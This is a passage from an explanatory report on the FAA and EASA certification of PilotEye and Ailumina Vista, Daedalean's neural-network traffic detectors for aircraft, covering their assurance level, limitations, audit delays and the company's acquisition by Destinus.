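PilotEye has been a more direct test of this process than any research detector. Daedalean developed it with Avidyne, a US maker of cockpit electronics. It uses cameras on a small aeroplane to look for other traffic, including gliders and drones that do not broadcast their position, and alerts the pilot. Ailumina Vista is the helicopter version.

In December 2021, Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, an approval to modify an existing aircraft type. EASA was to validate the result at the same time, according to the company's account in Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes*. Both products are intended to meet design assurance level C. In *Sylvain Alarie, Vice President of Engineering, Daedalean*, Sampson reported Alarie's view that the helicopter version would be the first certified airborne AI for a critical function.

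AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* explains why this application suits a first approval. Daedalean trains the network only in its laboratory, and the network does not change in flight. PilotEye also supplements existing traffic-avoidance systems instead of replacing them, which helps explain how level C could be enough despite the more severe ratings in the earlier hazard analysis.

Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told AOPA that the system is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Determinism makes tests repeatable but does not make the detector reliable. A deterministic network can miss a glider in the same image every time, and it may produce a different result for a slightly different image of that glider.

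Poor visibility is a more serious limitation. The system tolerates some dirt, fog and rain on the lens, but it performs worse as visibility drops. Haze also limits what the pilot can see, so the camera adds less independent protection in haze than in clear air. Daedalean has been working on adding infrared cameras and other sensors that depend less on visual conditions.

The certification date has slipped more than once. During the project, Avidyne's founder, Dan Schwinn, told Aerospace Testing International that the company was still aiming for certification that year, although the system's novelty brought some risk. By mid-2025, the two regulators had completed two of four audits and the company expected certification by the end of the year, according to AIN's promotional article *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*. AOPA reported that the third audit would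 start that summer. In this kind of software approval, the first two audits usually deal with planning and development, and the third with verification. The regulators had therefore accepted much of the approach, but not necessarily the final test results.

At the Paris Airshow in 2025, Gouverneur told Scerri in an interview for *Vertical* magazine that Daedalean had developed a certification method with both EASA and the FAA. Destinus, a Dutch manufacturer of uncrewed aircraft, completed its purchase of Daedalean in January 2026, according to Aerospace Testing International's *Destinus completes $225m acquisition of AI avionics firm Daedalean* (2026). ASDNews' *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* (2026) reported that Destinus's chief executive, Mikhail Kokorich, spoke of using the technology in interceptors, cruise missiles and drones while continuing to develop it for civil aviation.

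As of early October 2026, neither the companies nor the FAA or EASA are known to have announced an approval for PilotEye or Ailumina Vista. The delay is only weak evidence that the detector performs badly, because the applicants and regulators have been working out the certification method while using it, the industry standard is late, and the new owner may have other priorities. But the delay does count against the claim that a well-documented detector with a modest role can already be certified on a predictable schedule.

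To approve a neural network that warns pilots of traffic, a regulator would have to accept the developer's requirements, data, training process and hardware tests. An approval would therefore be important evidence that learning assurance works in practice. It would also show other developers that such a project is possible, even if they could not copy its confidential evidence.

Certification of PilotEye would not show that its network is safe enough to avoid traffic without a pilot, because that function would need a higher assurance level and a new hazard analysis. It also would not transfer to a pedestrian detector in a car, which has different requirements, data and operating conditions. Unless Daedalean or the regulators published the test results, pilots would know that PilotEye had met its requirement but not how often it misses a glider.
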